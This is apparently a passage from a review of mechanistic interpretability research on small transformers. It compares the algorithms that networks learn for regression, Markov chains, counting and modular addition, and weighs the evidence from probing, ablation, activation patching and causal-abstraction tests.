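Attention can compute the averages and products, but something else has to divide by V. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, showed how layer normalisation, a standard component that subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, could do this. Suppose the network builds the vector (V, c, −c, −V), where c is proportional to C(u − x̄) and tiny compared with V. The standard deviation is about V/√2, so normalisation turns c into about √2·c/V, which is proportional to C(u − x̄)/V.

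Hagiwara then trained ten small networks with different data and starting weights. Each had two layers of linear attention and four numbers per position, and learned from prompts of 50 noisy examples. The training target was the least squares prediction, and a penalty on the output weights encouraged a simple solution. To check whether the networks performed the proposed division, Hagiwara measured the correlation across 1,000 prompts between 1/V and the reciprocal of the standard deviation inside the second normalisation step.

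The correlation was above 0.9 in only two of the ten runs. These four runs show how little it had to do with accuracy:

| Run | Average squared error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000058 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.000109 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.000095 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.000090 | 0.46 |

An error of 0.0001 means a prediction was typically off by about 0.01, on outputs that usually vary by more than 1. By that measure, all four networks matched least squares very closely. Run 5 showed the strongest sign of the proposed division but was slightly less accurate than runs 6 and 10.

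Even in run 1, the outputs did not show the whole computation. Hagiwara expressed the output as a weighted sum of ten possible terms. The three terms in the least squares formula had weights within 0.003 of the correct values, and the other seven had weights close to zero. But different parts of the network contributed large extra terms that nearly cancelled. For example, one part added 0.722ȳ/V, while the others together subtracted 0.720ȳ/V.

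These experiments trained tiny networks directly on least squares answers, so they don't show which method a larger transformer would learn from ordinary data. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a network used another method, because it could have divided by V somewhere else. But a few months earlier, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) described ten runs with a similar outcome. Again only two runs had a correlation above 0.9, and the most accurate run had a correlation of just 0.51. Hagiwara concluded that the network must have some other way of finding the line.

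## Can models that give the same answers run different algorithms?

Hagiwara's regression networks suggested that models that give the same answers can run different algorithms, but nobody worked out what the networks without the proposed division did instead. Markov chains are a clearer case, because we can write out two circuits that perform bigram inference and trace both on the same prompt.

### Bigram inference without an induction head

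Gibson and colleagues found that a task recognition head, the circuit their models use for retrieval, can make the same predictions as an induction head.

This circuit averages vectors for pairs of neighbouring symbols, and a feed-forward block combines the average with the current symbol. For retrieval, the average has to identify a stored chain, but it could instead record how common each pair is. In A A B A A, half of the four pairs are AA, a quarter are AB and a quarter are BA. The current symbol is A, so the feed-forward block needs only the pairs that start with A, and it predicts another A with probability

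(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3

The induction head also gives 2/3. It selects the positions that follow an A and then averages, while the task recognition head averages everything and then selects the pairs that start with A.

Averaging first means carrying more numbers. The induction head's second attention layer needs to pass on only V shares, one for each possible next symbol. The task vector must hold the whole table of about V² numbers, because the circuit doesn't use the current symbol until later. With ten symbols, that is about 100 numbers instead of 10.

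Gibson and colleagues tested this in their small model of the task recognition head, which cannot form an induction head. When the task vector had room for about V² numbers and there were very many training chains, the model's loss approached that of bigram inference on both training chains and new ones. But with few training chains, the same model instead learned to distinguish them and retrieve their stored rows, even though the task vector had room for the full bigram table.

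They also forced the second attention layer of a full transformer to spread its attention evenly, which rules out an induction head. When the residual stream had about V² dimensions, the usual four phases still appeared.

So we can't infer a model's circuit from a phase map. Attention patterns could mislead us too. In the main experiments, broad attention in the second layer indicated bigram retrieval, but a model that performs bigram inference with a task vector would also have broad attention there, so we would misidentify its algorithm if we classified it by attention alone.

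The main models did attend to matches during bigram inference, which supports the explanation that they use an induction head. It is less clear which circuit Park and colleagues' wider model learned, because its 256 numbers per position are enough for either one and its phase map can't distinguish between them.

An intervention could distinguish the two circuits. Suppose the model reads a prompt ending in A, and we replace the output of its second attention layer with the output from a different chain's prompt ending in B. With an induction head, the replacement contains only what followed B, so the model should predict from the other chain's row for B. With a task recognition head, the replacement contains the other chain's whole table, so the model should predict from that chain's row for A.

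### Two ways to count symbols

Counting a symbol's occurrences involves a similar choice between comparing symbols in the attention layer and separating them in the feed-forward block. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained one-layer transformers to replace each symbol in a sequence with the number of times it occurs there. For A B D D B B, the correct output is 1 3 2 2 3 3. Each position can attend to the whole sequence, including later symbols.

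They describe two solutions. Relation-based counting compares symbols with one another. Suppose that the alphabet is A, B, C and D, that the four embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles, and that every sequence begins with a start token whose embedding is the sum of all four. At a position that holds a B, attention gives a weight of 1 to the start token and to each of the three Bs, and 0 to everything else. The residual stream then contains the position's own B, the start token and three more Bs. One hidden unit can measure how far this total points in the start token's direction:

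1 + 4 + 3 = 8

The same sum is 7 for a D and 6 for the A, so subtracting 5 always gives the count.

In inventory-based counting, the attention layer gives every position the same average of the sequence, without comparing symbols. For a sequence with one A, three Bs and two Ds, this average is A/6 + B/2 + D/3. Each position then adds its own symbol, so a position that holds a B contains 3/2 of B. The feed-forward block has one hidden unit for each symbol in the alphabet, which subtracts 1 from the amount of that symbol and returns zero if the result is negative. At this position, only the unit for B has a nonzero output, 1/2, and multiplying it by the sequence length of 6 gives 3, the number of Bs.

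In the main experiments, there were 32 symbols and sequences had ten positions. If the embedding size is at least 32, all the symbols can be at right angles, and the type of attention determines how many hidden units a perfect solution needs:

| Type of attention | Hidden units | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights for every sequence | 32 | Inventory-based |
| Weights depend on the symbols, softmax, no start token | 32 | Inventory-based |
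| Weights depend on the symbols, no softmax | 1 | Relation-based |
| Weights depend on the symbols, softmax and start token | 1 | Relation-based |

Because softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, any direction that all the symbols share gets the same total weight whatever the count. A start token avoids this by taking a share of the attention that varies with the count. For example, if attention were split equally among the start token and all matching symbols, the start token's share would be 1/4 at a B, 1/3 at a D and 1/2 at the A.

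The trained models resembled these designs but did not match them exactly. One model with a start token and two hidden units reached 99.9% accuracy, but it attended less to matching symbols than to different ones, which is the opposite of the design. The start token's share of attention still tracked the count. When Behrens and colleagues fed artificial mixtures of embeddings to the feed-forward block, the block's answer changed with the amount of the start token in the mixture. In a model with fixed attention weights, the answer depended mainly on the amount of the position's own symbol, as an inventory requires.

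With an embedding size below 32, the embeddings overlap and other symbols disturb the count. A model can tolerate some error because counts are whole numbers, but without softmax, the construction for fixed attention with 32 hidden units still needs an embedding size of at least 29, and the one for relation-based counting with one hidden unit needs at least 30. If attention depends on the symbols, softmax can suppress the weak overlaps between different symbols, so the required embedding size grows only with the logarithm of the alphabet size. Such a model needs one hidden unit if it has a start token and 32 if it doesn't. Small embeddings therefore favour attention with softmax, and a narrow feed-forward block favours relation-based counting.

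Some models have enough capacity for both solutions. We can't tell from accuracy which one they use, since both can be perfect. Behrens and colleagues found one dominant direction in the feed-forward weights of such models, as relation-based counting would suggest, along with weaker signs of 32 separate directions. The models may combine the two solutions, but this is still unresolved.

### Clock and Pizza

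The best-known dispute of this kind is about modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers modulo 59 and found two procedures in networks that answered every test question correctly.

Both procedures place each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 and the whole number k sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. A network usually has several such circles, each with a different k.

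The Clock procedure adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates of a by coordinates of b. It gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza procedure takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead. This point lies inside the circle, at

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The line from the centre through this point depends only on the sum. The feed-forward block can work out the answer from that line using absolute values, which are easier for it to compute than products. The score is approximately

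|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza score depend on how far apart the two numbers are. An ordinary 12-hour clock with k = 1 shows the difference:

| Numbers | Answer | Clock score for the answer | Pizza score for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

When two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, the point halfway between them is the centre, and the network can't use it to find the answer. It can make up for this by using other circles, where the same numbers are closer together.

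The main test measures whether the score for the correct answer depends on a − b:

distance irrelevance = (average spread among pairs with the same difference) / (spread among all pairs)

The spread is a standard deviation. If the difference between the numbers determines the score, as in the Pizza formula, the ratio is 0. The ratio was 0.17 for a network with fixed, uniform attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues classed the first as Pizza and the second as Clock.

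"The Clock and the Pizza" also compares how the scores respond to small changes in each of the two embeddings. Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect. Clock multiplies them, so changing one generally has a different effect from changing the other. The similarity between the two responses was 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network.

A further test removed some of the circles. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91% with three circles left and 33% with one, and it failed when the numbers differed by particular amounts. The Clock network still answered every question correctly with three circles.

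As more of the attention was made trainable, networks switched from learning Pizza to learning Clock at a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks needed more trainable attention to switch, perhaps because width helps the feed-forward block more than it helps attention.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, 2025) dispute that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. They downloaded the original Clock network and grouped the neurons in its feed-forward block by the circle they used. Within one group, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the points filled a disc, as in the Pizza network.

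Their explanation starts from the input to a typical neuron, which is approximately

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

If φ₁ and φ₂ are equal in every neuron, the whole group depends only on cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb, which are twice the coordinates of Pizza's halfway point. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that φ₁ and φ₂ were usually equal or nearly equal across hundreds of trained networks, whether or not attention was trainable. They also found that neither of the earlier measures always separated the two kinds of network.

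This is good evidence that networks with trainable attention do much of their computation with the Pizza algorithm. However, the same analysis found a very strong statistical difference between the two kinds of network in how symmetrically they respond to the two inputs. A few neurons in the networks with trainable attention also responded directly to the sum, as we would expect from Clock. These networks may mostly use Pizza, with attention adding some multiplication.

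*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes both as versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the approximate version, each circle favours a set of plausible answers, and the network picks the answer common to these sets. The paper compares this to a search method that programmers can implement with different data structures.

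At that level, Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm. But the Pizza formula predicts which pairs of numbers a network will get wrong when it loses a circle, and the shared description doesn't.

### Several procedures in one model

In modular addition, each number keeps its meaning throughout training, so a network can give it a fixed place on a circle. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) removed this option by using letters whose meanings change with every prompt. Each prompt lists facts such as kc = f, where the letters stand for elements of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements into another. A four-layer transformer learned to complete new facts almost perfectly when the prompt contained enough others.

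Several procedures often give the right answer. If dp = p already appears in the prompt, the model can copy it. If dc = c appears, the model can infer that d is the identity, the element that leaves others unchanged, and conclude that dp = p. Once the prompt contains 200 facts, copying is enough to answer about 90% of ordinary questions, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the model can do anything else.

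Todd and colleagues therefore built prompts that isolated five procedures. With 50 facts in the prompt, the model scored 97% to 100% on four of them: copying a fact, copying it with the two letters swapped, recognising the identity, and cancellation. Cancellation finds the answer by ruling out the alternatives. Suppose a group has three elements, k, m and r, and the prompt contains kk = m and km = r. Combining k with different elements always gives different results, so kr must be k. The model scored only 60% on the fifth procedure, associativity, which chains several facts together.

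To test copying, they took the output of one attention head on a prompt that allowed copying and inserted it into a prompt that did not. One head in the final layer raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08. The same head also handled swapped facts, with an average effect of 0.48. When they added a false kc = j to a prompt that contained kc = f, the head promoted both answers.

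Recognising the identity involves two heads: one raises the scores of both letters in the question, and the copying head lowers the score of whichever letter the earlier facts show to be the identity. To test this, the researchers took a question without an identity and shifted the final attention layer's output in the direction that normally marks identity questions. This gave the two letters nearly equal scores. Adding a false fact that made one of them look like the identity lowered that letter's score, as predicted.

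For cancellation, they looked for two sets inside the model: the letters that belong to the group and the letters that earlier facts exclude. They trained a projection to find a 16-dimensional part of the final attention layer's output that carried the first set. When they moved this part from one prompt to another, the model gave the answer predicted by removing the second prompt's excluded letters from the first prompt's group, with 99.8% accuracy. A similar search for the excluded letters also worked well. This evidence is slightly weaker than the copying result, because they trained the projections to produce the predicted answers but used the copying head unchanged.

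They didn't test associativity with interventions. To estimate how much the five procedures could explain, they wrote each as a short program and applied the programs in turn to questions that copying couldn't answer. Averaged over prompts of different lengths, identity recognition solved 28.7% of these questions, cancellation another 39.1% and associativity another 16.9%. Together they solved 84.7%, close to the model's 87.3%. But the model had learned associativity only partly, so more of its correct answers probably come from unidentified procedures than this small gap suggests.

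Because the copying head also lowers the score of the identity, we can't assign one algorithm to each component. Even on copying questions, the head promoted whichever letter it attended to, right or wrong, more than 97% of the time. In some groups, swapping two letters changes the answer, so other parts of the model have to correct the head.

### Different weights, same core

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) examines what separately trained models have in common. Three one-layer transformers learned the same four-state Markov chain. At each step, the chain stays where it is with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves to the next state in a cycle. The models started from different random weights, and their final weights were almost uncorrelated.

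Schiffman searched each model's 64-dimensional activations for directions that varied a lot and strongly affected the output. With only a core of three such directions left in place, each model's accuracy stayed at 74.8%, almost the best possible. Without this core, accuracy fell to between 24% and 26%, about chance.

The three cores were at angles of 76° to 89° to one another. Random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular, so these large angles are less surprising than they seem. The cores' overlap was about 0.03 on Schiffman's measure, compared with an expected average of about 0.05 for random subspaces.

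The activity inside the cores was much more similar. Schiffman looked for matching directions in each pair of cores. The first two correlations were 0.999, and the third was between 0.93 and 0.96. The third is the most informative because, in a larger comparison with twelve models, random subspaces reached 0.89 and 0.65 on the first two but only 0.16 on the third.

For each core, Schiffman also fitted a matrix that predicts the next state from the current one, then compared the matrices' eigenvalues. Eigenvalues describe how a matrix stretches and rotates space, and they don't depend on the choice of coordinates. Apart from the eigenvalue of 1 that every transition matrix has, the chain's eigenvalues are 0.75 + 0.25i, 0.75 − 0.25i and 0.5. All three cores matched the complex pair to two decimal places, and their values for the third were 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48.

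This match doesn't show that the models calculate the chain's dynamics internally. Schiffman takes it as evidence that the cores represent those dynamics, but a code for the current symbol would explain it more simply. With only one chain to learn, a model needs to represent only the current symbol. Four symbols, measured relative to their average, take up three dimensions. Any linear code for the current symbol would then give the chain's eigenvalues, because Schiffman fitted the matrix to a sequence of symbols that the chain generated.

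The three models keep and use the same information, up to a change of coordinates, but they differ in their weights and in the directions that carry the information. The comparison does not show whether their attention and feed-forward blocks produce the core through the same steps.

Schiffman applied the method to three networks trained on modular addition and found that they had less in common. All three had cores that performed the same kind of operation, rotating when the number increased by one, but they used different sets of rotation speeds.

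## Which internal tests show that a model uses an algorithm?

Two models can represent the same information and still process it in different steps. To find out which steps a model takes, researchers read its activations, remove them, swap them between prompts, or cut the network down to a few connections. These tests support different claims and can give conflicting results for the same model.

They disagreed sharply in the base-conversion study by Darade and Thorat, who ran all four on transformers that answered 99.83% of held-out questions correctly. Each model receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and has to report

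⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the textbook method calculates 16¹ = 16, divides 255 by 16 to get 15.94, rounds down to 15, and takes the remainder on division by 16, which is again 15. Darade and Thorat asked whether the models compute these intermediate values.

### Linear probes

A linear probe estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of the activations at one place in the network. The researcher fits the weights on some prompts and tests them on others. A high R² on the test prompts shows only that the quantity can be read from those activations, not that the model uses it.

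Darade and Thorat's probes worked very well:

| Quantity | Where it was easiest to read | R² from activations | R² from N, B and D directly | Largest share of the possible gain that came from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | Digit-position token, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 98% |
| N / B^D | Digit-position token, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Answer | Second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 89% |

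All three quantities are much easier to read from the activations than from the raw inputs. But the intermediate quantities were also quite readable in networks with random weights, sometimes nearly as readable as after training. The last column compares the gain from training with the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one. For the quotient, training never closed more than a third of that gap.

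A likely reason is that the probe data for each model had only ten bases and at most ten digit positions, so B^D could take at most 100 values. A random network with 384 numbers per position may separate that many combinations, so the probe only has to learn a value for each. Without the untrained networks, the R² of 0.96 would have looked like much stronger evidence that the models had learned to divide.

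### Ablation

Ablation removes an activation, usually by replacing it with zeros or with its average over many prompts. If the predictions get worse, the model was relying on something in that activation. The result doesn't show which information the model was using, since one activation can carry many kinds.

The result also depends on the replacement value. Suppose a model trained on the Sticky and Coin chains stores the posterior probability of Sticky, which is 0.85 after A A A A, and predicts another A with probability 0.84. Replacing the stored value with an average of 0.5 changes the prediction to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. Replacing it with zero gives 0.50, because zero means the chain is certainly Coin. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider averages slightly more principled, since there is no general reason to treat zero as neutral.

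Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant. In some language models, backup attention heads take over when researchers remove the heads that normally do a job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which the backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation measured only about 30% of it.

Darade and Thorat blocked the output positions from attending to the digit-position token, where the probes had found the quotient. Blocking this attention in all ten layers cut accuracy to 32%. Accuracy was still 99.75% when they blocked only layers 4 to 9, and 91% when they blocked layers 2 to 9, but also blocking layer 1 lowered it to 35%. So the models depend mostly on information that the output positions get from this token in the early layers, before the layer where the quotient is easiest to recover. This is evidence against the textbook method, but it isn't decisive,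 because the quotient can also be recovered fairly well in the early layers.

### Activation patching

Patching replaces a model's activations with ones that the same model produced on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. A researcher can locate the parts of the model that deal with the landmark by inserting activations from "The Louvre is in" and checking whether "Paris" becomes more likely than "Rome". Inserting activations from the Italian version would instead locate the parts that record the language.

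This control over what changes is the main advantage of patching, but it also means that patching misses parts of the network that do the same thing on both prompts, such as those that register that the answer is a place.

The direction of the swap matters as well. Suppose that a model answers correctly on a "clean" prompt but not on a "corrupted" one, and that two components, A and B, feed into the answer:

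| How A and B combine | Copy A from the clean run into the corrupted run | Copy A from the corrupted run into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both | No effect | Answer breaks |
| Either one is enough | Answer restored | No effect |

Copying activations from a clean run into a corrupted run tests whether a signal is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the signal is necessary. A researcher who tries only one direction can miss part of a circuit. A late component can restore the whole answer on its own because its clean activation already contains the results of the earlier steps.

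Darade and Thorat patched only what the output positions read from the digit-position token, without changing that token's own activations. When they patched layer 1 using a donor prompt that specified a different digit, 68% of the answers switched to the donor's answer and 25% did not change. The switch rate varied a lot across the three trained models and was only 43% in one of them.

Patching every layer switched 99.84% of the answers when only the digit position differed, and none when only the number or only the base differed. This rules out the possibility that this route carries the quotient. The original prompts were the same in all three conditions, so the choice of questions can't explain the difference. A separate five-layer model showed the same pattern.

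The equivalent test supports the proposed algorithm in Markov chain models. Gibson and colleagues inserted a task vector from one chain and got predictions for another.

### Circuits that work on their own

Researchers can also keep a proposed circuit and remove everything else in the model. If the model still performs the task, the circuit is sufficient for it, at least on the prompts tested.

Darade and Thorat searched backwards from the output positions for attention connections whose removal clearly reduced accuracy. The resulting circuits kept about 20% of the candidate connections, counting each layer separately, and had 93.4% accuracy on the held-out questions. Of the 18 connections between positions that appeared in any of the three models' circuits, 17 appeared in all three.

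In these circuits, the number, the base and the digit position reach the output positions along mostly separate routes. Changing the search thresholds never revealed a stable connection that combined all three before that point. This extends the patching result, which had ruled out the quotient on only one route.

The circuit restricts where information can go but leaves the feed-forward blocks intact, so it reveals little about the calculation at the end of the routes. Darade and Thorat left that question open. They also don't claim that the circuit is the smallest possible or the only one. Their search tested one connection at a time, so it could have discarded both of two connections that can replace each other, which might account for some of the missing accuracy.

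Each test can miss different problems, so agreement among them is better evidence than a very strong result on one. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), strong evidence for a circuit requires that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

### Causal abstraction

Patching experiments often ask only whether the output moves towards the donor's. Causal abstraction is a stricter, formal standard. It matches each variable in an algorithm with a part of the network, and requires that

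network(base prompt, with the part set to its value on the donor prompt) = algorithm(base prompt, with the variable set to its value on the donor prompt)

for every pair of prompts. Researchers usually report the share of pairs for which the two sides agree, called interchange intervention accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues use the example of a puzzle about two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. A natural algorithm uses one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, then checks whether the two variables are equal.

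In a small hand-built network, with objects coded as 0 or 1, two hidden units calculate max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both units are zero exactly when the first pair matches, so together they correspond to the first variable. For the base prompt (1, 1, 0, 1), the answer is no because the first pair matches and the second doesn't. If the two units instead take their values from a donor prompt that begins 0, 1, the algorithm predicts yes, because both pairs now differ. The network does answer yes, even when the donor prompt is (0, 1, 1, 1), which would itself give no. This test is stricter than checking whether the network gives the donor's answer, because the right output depends on both prompts.

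Trained networks rarely keep a variable in its own set of units. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on this same puzzle that matched the algorithm only after researchers rotated the activations of a hidden layer. A rotation replaces the original units with new coordinates, each a weighted sum of the old ones, and the researcher swaps one or more of these coordinates between prompts. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find the rotation for which the swaps' effects best match the algorithm's predictions. This makes the method powerful, but the search optimises for the same match that the method is supposed to test.

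### How flexible can the mapping be?

Sutter and colleagues proved that almost any network can match any algorithm if the change of coordinates can be any reversible function. Their main assumptions are that activations never lose information about the prompt, that every layer can still lead to every possible output, and that the network solves the task. A complicated enough function can then carry out the algorithm in place of the network, by working out both prompts from the activations, calculating what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and picking an activation that produces this answer.

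Experiments suggest this problem arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. A language model with 410 million parameters began to learn this task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible mapping with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout training, even when the model's weights were still random. Flexible mappings also matched the algorithm to smaller models that never learned the task.

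The usual response is to restrict the mapping. With a linear mapping, the score for the 410-million-parameter model rose roughly in step with its ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training. One reason to prefer linear mappings, according to Geiger and colleagues, is that later parts of the system can plausibly make easy use of information that a linear readout can recover. They accept that some networks store information in other ways, so the restriction is an assumption about the network and could cause a researcher to miss an algorithm that is there.

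Linear mappings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the deliberately absurd rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Suppose a language model stores two numbers, g and n. The first, g, is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman" and has no effect on the verb. The second, n, makes the verb singular when it is negative and plural when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is negative for both, say −0.5.

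If we rotate the coordinates so that they are proportional to g + n and g − n, and copy only g + n from the "woman" prompt into the "man" prompt, the sum changes from −1.5 to 0.5 and the difference stays at −0.5. This gives g = 0 and n = 0.5. The verb becomes plural, as the absurd rule predicts, although the model never uses gender to choose a verb. The swap changes the verb because g + n combines a direction that separates the prompts with an unrelated direction that controls the output.

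*Parasite Features* reports a less obvious case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. The proposed variable was whether to carry a one. If the model uses it, replacing its value in 27 + 64 with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such swaps worked well with a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation. But when the researchers removed the two-dimensional plane that the mapping used, the model's accuracy was still 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they removed random planes. The model hardly needs this plane to add, even though changing it can control the answer.

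The researchers also moved activations around the plane to see where the output changed. A prompt's position along one diagonal showed whether it involved a carry, but only movement along the other diagonal changed the answer. In a test of subject-verb agreement in another language model, by contrast, prompts with singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produced the matching verb forms. This check is helpful because it compares natural activations with those the swaps create. The ablation result is weaker on its own because backup components could hide the damage.

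### When several explanations pass

More than one explanation can pass even when the rules for the mapping are fixed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that they could list its possible circuits. It has two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

One network contained 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and tested which parts of the network matched them. Both algorithms matched perfectly under interchange interventions, with 159 such matches in all.

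One unit can support different readings. Suppose a unit adds two binary inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. If we count everything above 0 as true, the unit computes OR, and if we count only 2 as true, it computes AND.

Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of interpreted circuits rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are very different from large transformers, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in them needs to show why.

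The problem is probably less severe for models of Markov chains than for logic gates, because a probability constrains an explanation much more than a true-or-false variable does. If a model stores a posterior, changing it from 0.85 to 0.10 has to move the prediction by a specific amount. Accidental matches are therefore less likely, but several circuits could still carry the same posterior.

One response is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues point to a dispute over swaps that work by activating normally dormant pathways. Makelov and colleagues argued that such swaps misrepresent the model's mechanism, and Wu and colleagues replied in part that the resulting explanation can still be used to predict and control the model's behaviour. That may be enough for someone who only wants to control a model, but it's much less satisfying for someone asking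 which algorithm training produced, since two incompatible algorithms can't both be the answer.

Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for people who want a single explanation. For example, the criteria could require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and include a causal reason for leaving out any component. They doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would be enough, because one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

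Geiger and colleagues accept a broad definition of implementation, under which even a strange mapping can count, but argue that a good explanation should also predict the network's behaviour on inputs that were not used to find the mapping. If a network has a general variable for "these two objects match", that variable should still work when the objects are arrows instead of faces. Flexible mappings often fail this kind of test. Sutter and colleagues found that one mapping had low accuracy on sentences with names it had not been trained on.

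### Tests with known answers

Researchers can also judge how far to trust a method by testing it on models whose algorithm is already known. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a human-readable program into transformer weights, so the algorithm is known in advance. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 more realistic transformers, trained to contain known circuits, and describes tests of five circuit-finding methods on 16 of them. These models help identify methods that miss a circuit or report one that isn't there, but ordinary training may produce messier solutions.

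In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained ordinary two-layer transformers on data from a known source. The source moves among four hidden states according to a fixed transition matrix, and at each step its current state produces one of six visible symbols. The first state produces its most common symbol with probability 0.78 in the easy version, 0.45 in the medium version and 0.24 in the hard version, so the symbols reveal less about the state in the harder versions. All 15 models came within about 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible loss.

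The test groups each model's activations into four clusters, matches the clusters with the hidden states, and counts how often the model moves from one cluster to another. If the clusters work like the source's states, these counts should reproduce the source's transition matrix. Repeating the analysis on an untrained network and with shuffled cluster labels shows how much of any match could have arisen without training. Abdullah X also swapped activations between prompts, both within and across clusters, and measured how much the predictions changed. All values below are KL divergences in nats.

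| Version | Error in transition matrix, trained | Untrained | Shuffled | Change after a swap within a cluster | Change after a swap between clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.009 | 0.236 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.007 | 0.080 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

The easy version gives the most accurate matrix, but this is poor evidence of learning because the untrained network does almost as well. When a symbol nearly identifies the state, even random weights separate the states. In the medium version, training clearly improves the match, and swaps between clusters change the predictions about eleven times as much as swaps within them. These results are the study's best evidence that training produced something like a set of states that the model uses.

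A further test replaced an activation with the average for a chosen cluster, then compared the model's output with the symbol probabilities of the matching state. In the medium version, using the right cluster reduced the divergence between them from 0.385 to 0.188, while using a wrong cluster gave 0.394. In the hard version, the right and wrong clusters gave nearly equal divergences of 0.022 and 0.023.

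Linear probes would have missed most of these differences. They recovered the ideal predictor's beliefs about the hidden state with an R² of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.78 in the three versions, but did no better on trained networks than on untrained ones.

The method can fail in the hard version even if the models predict well, because they may not contain four separate clusters to find. An ideal predictor tracks a probability for each possible state, since the current state is never certain. When the symbols reveal little about the state, these probabilities vary smoothly instead of forming separate groups. A model can therefore predict almost perfectly without containing a copy of the machine that produced its data.

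In this benchmark, the source is known but the internal algorithm isn't, unlike with a compiled transformer, so the benchmark can't show directly whether the method found the right algorithm. Abdullah X also gave the clustering procedure the correct number of states and used the true states to label the clusters. Neither the correct number nor the true states are available for a language model trained on ordinary text.

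## Do large language models switch between strategies in the same way?

Large language models contain induction heads and task vectors, as small models do, and they can recognise familiar tasks and adapt to some unfamiliar ones. But there isn't yet good evidence that they go through the same sequence of strategies as they train, from counting to an induction head and then to retrieval. Most studies test finished models on different prompts, which reveals little about how their strategies developed during training.

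### Induction heads and the 500th token

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads account for much of in-context learning in language models. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This difference grew when induction heads formed during training, and in small attention-only models it shrank when they removed those heads.

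Removing most other heads seemed to raise the score. Suppose an intact model has a loss of 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, for a score of 0.4. If removing a head raises these losses to 3.6 and 2.8, the score doubles to 0.8, even though the model is worse at both positions. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge of language or earlier text, so the earlier text makes up for some of the damage.

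The score also doesn't measure whether a model can follow examples of a task. A story that keeps mentioning the same characters gets easier to predict as it goes on, even though it contains no such examples.

### Task vectors and function vectors

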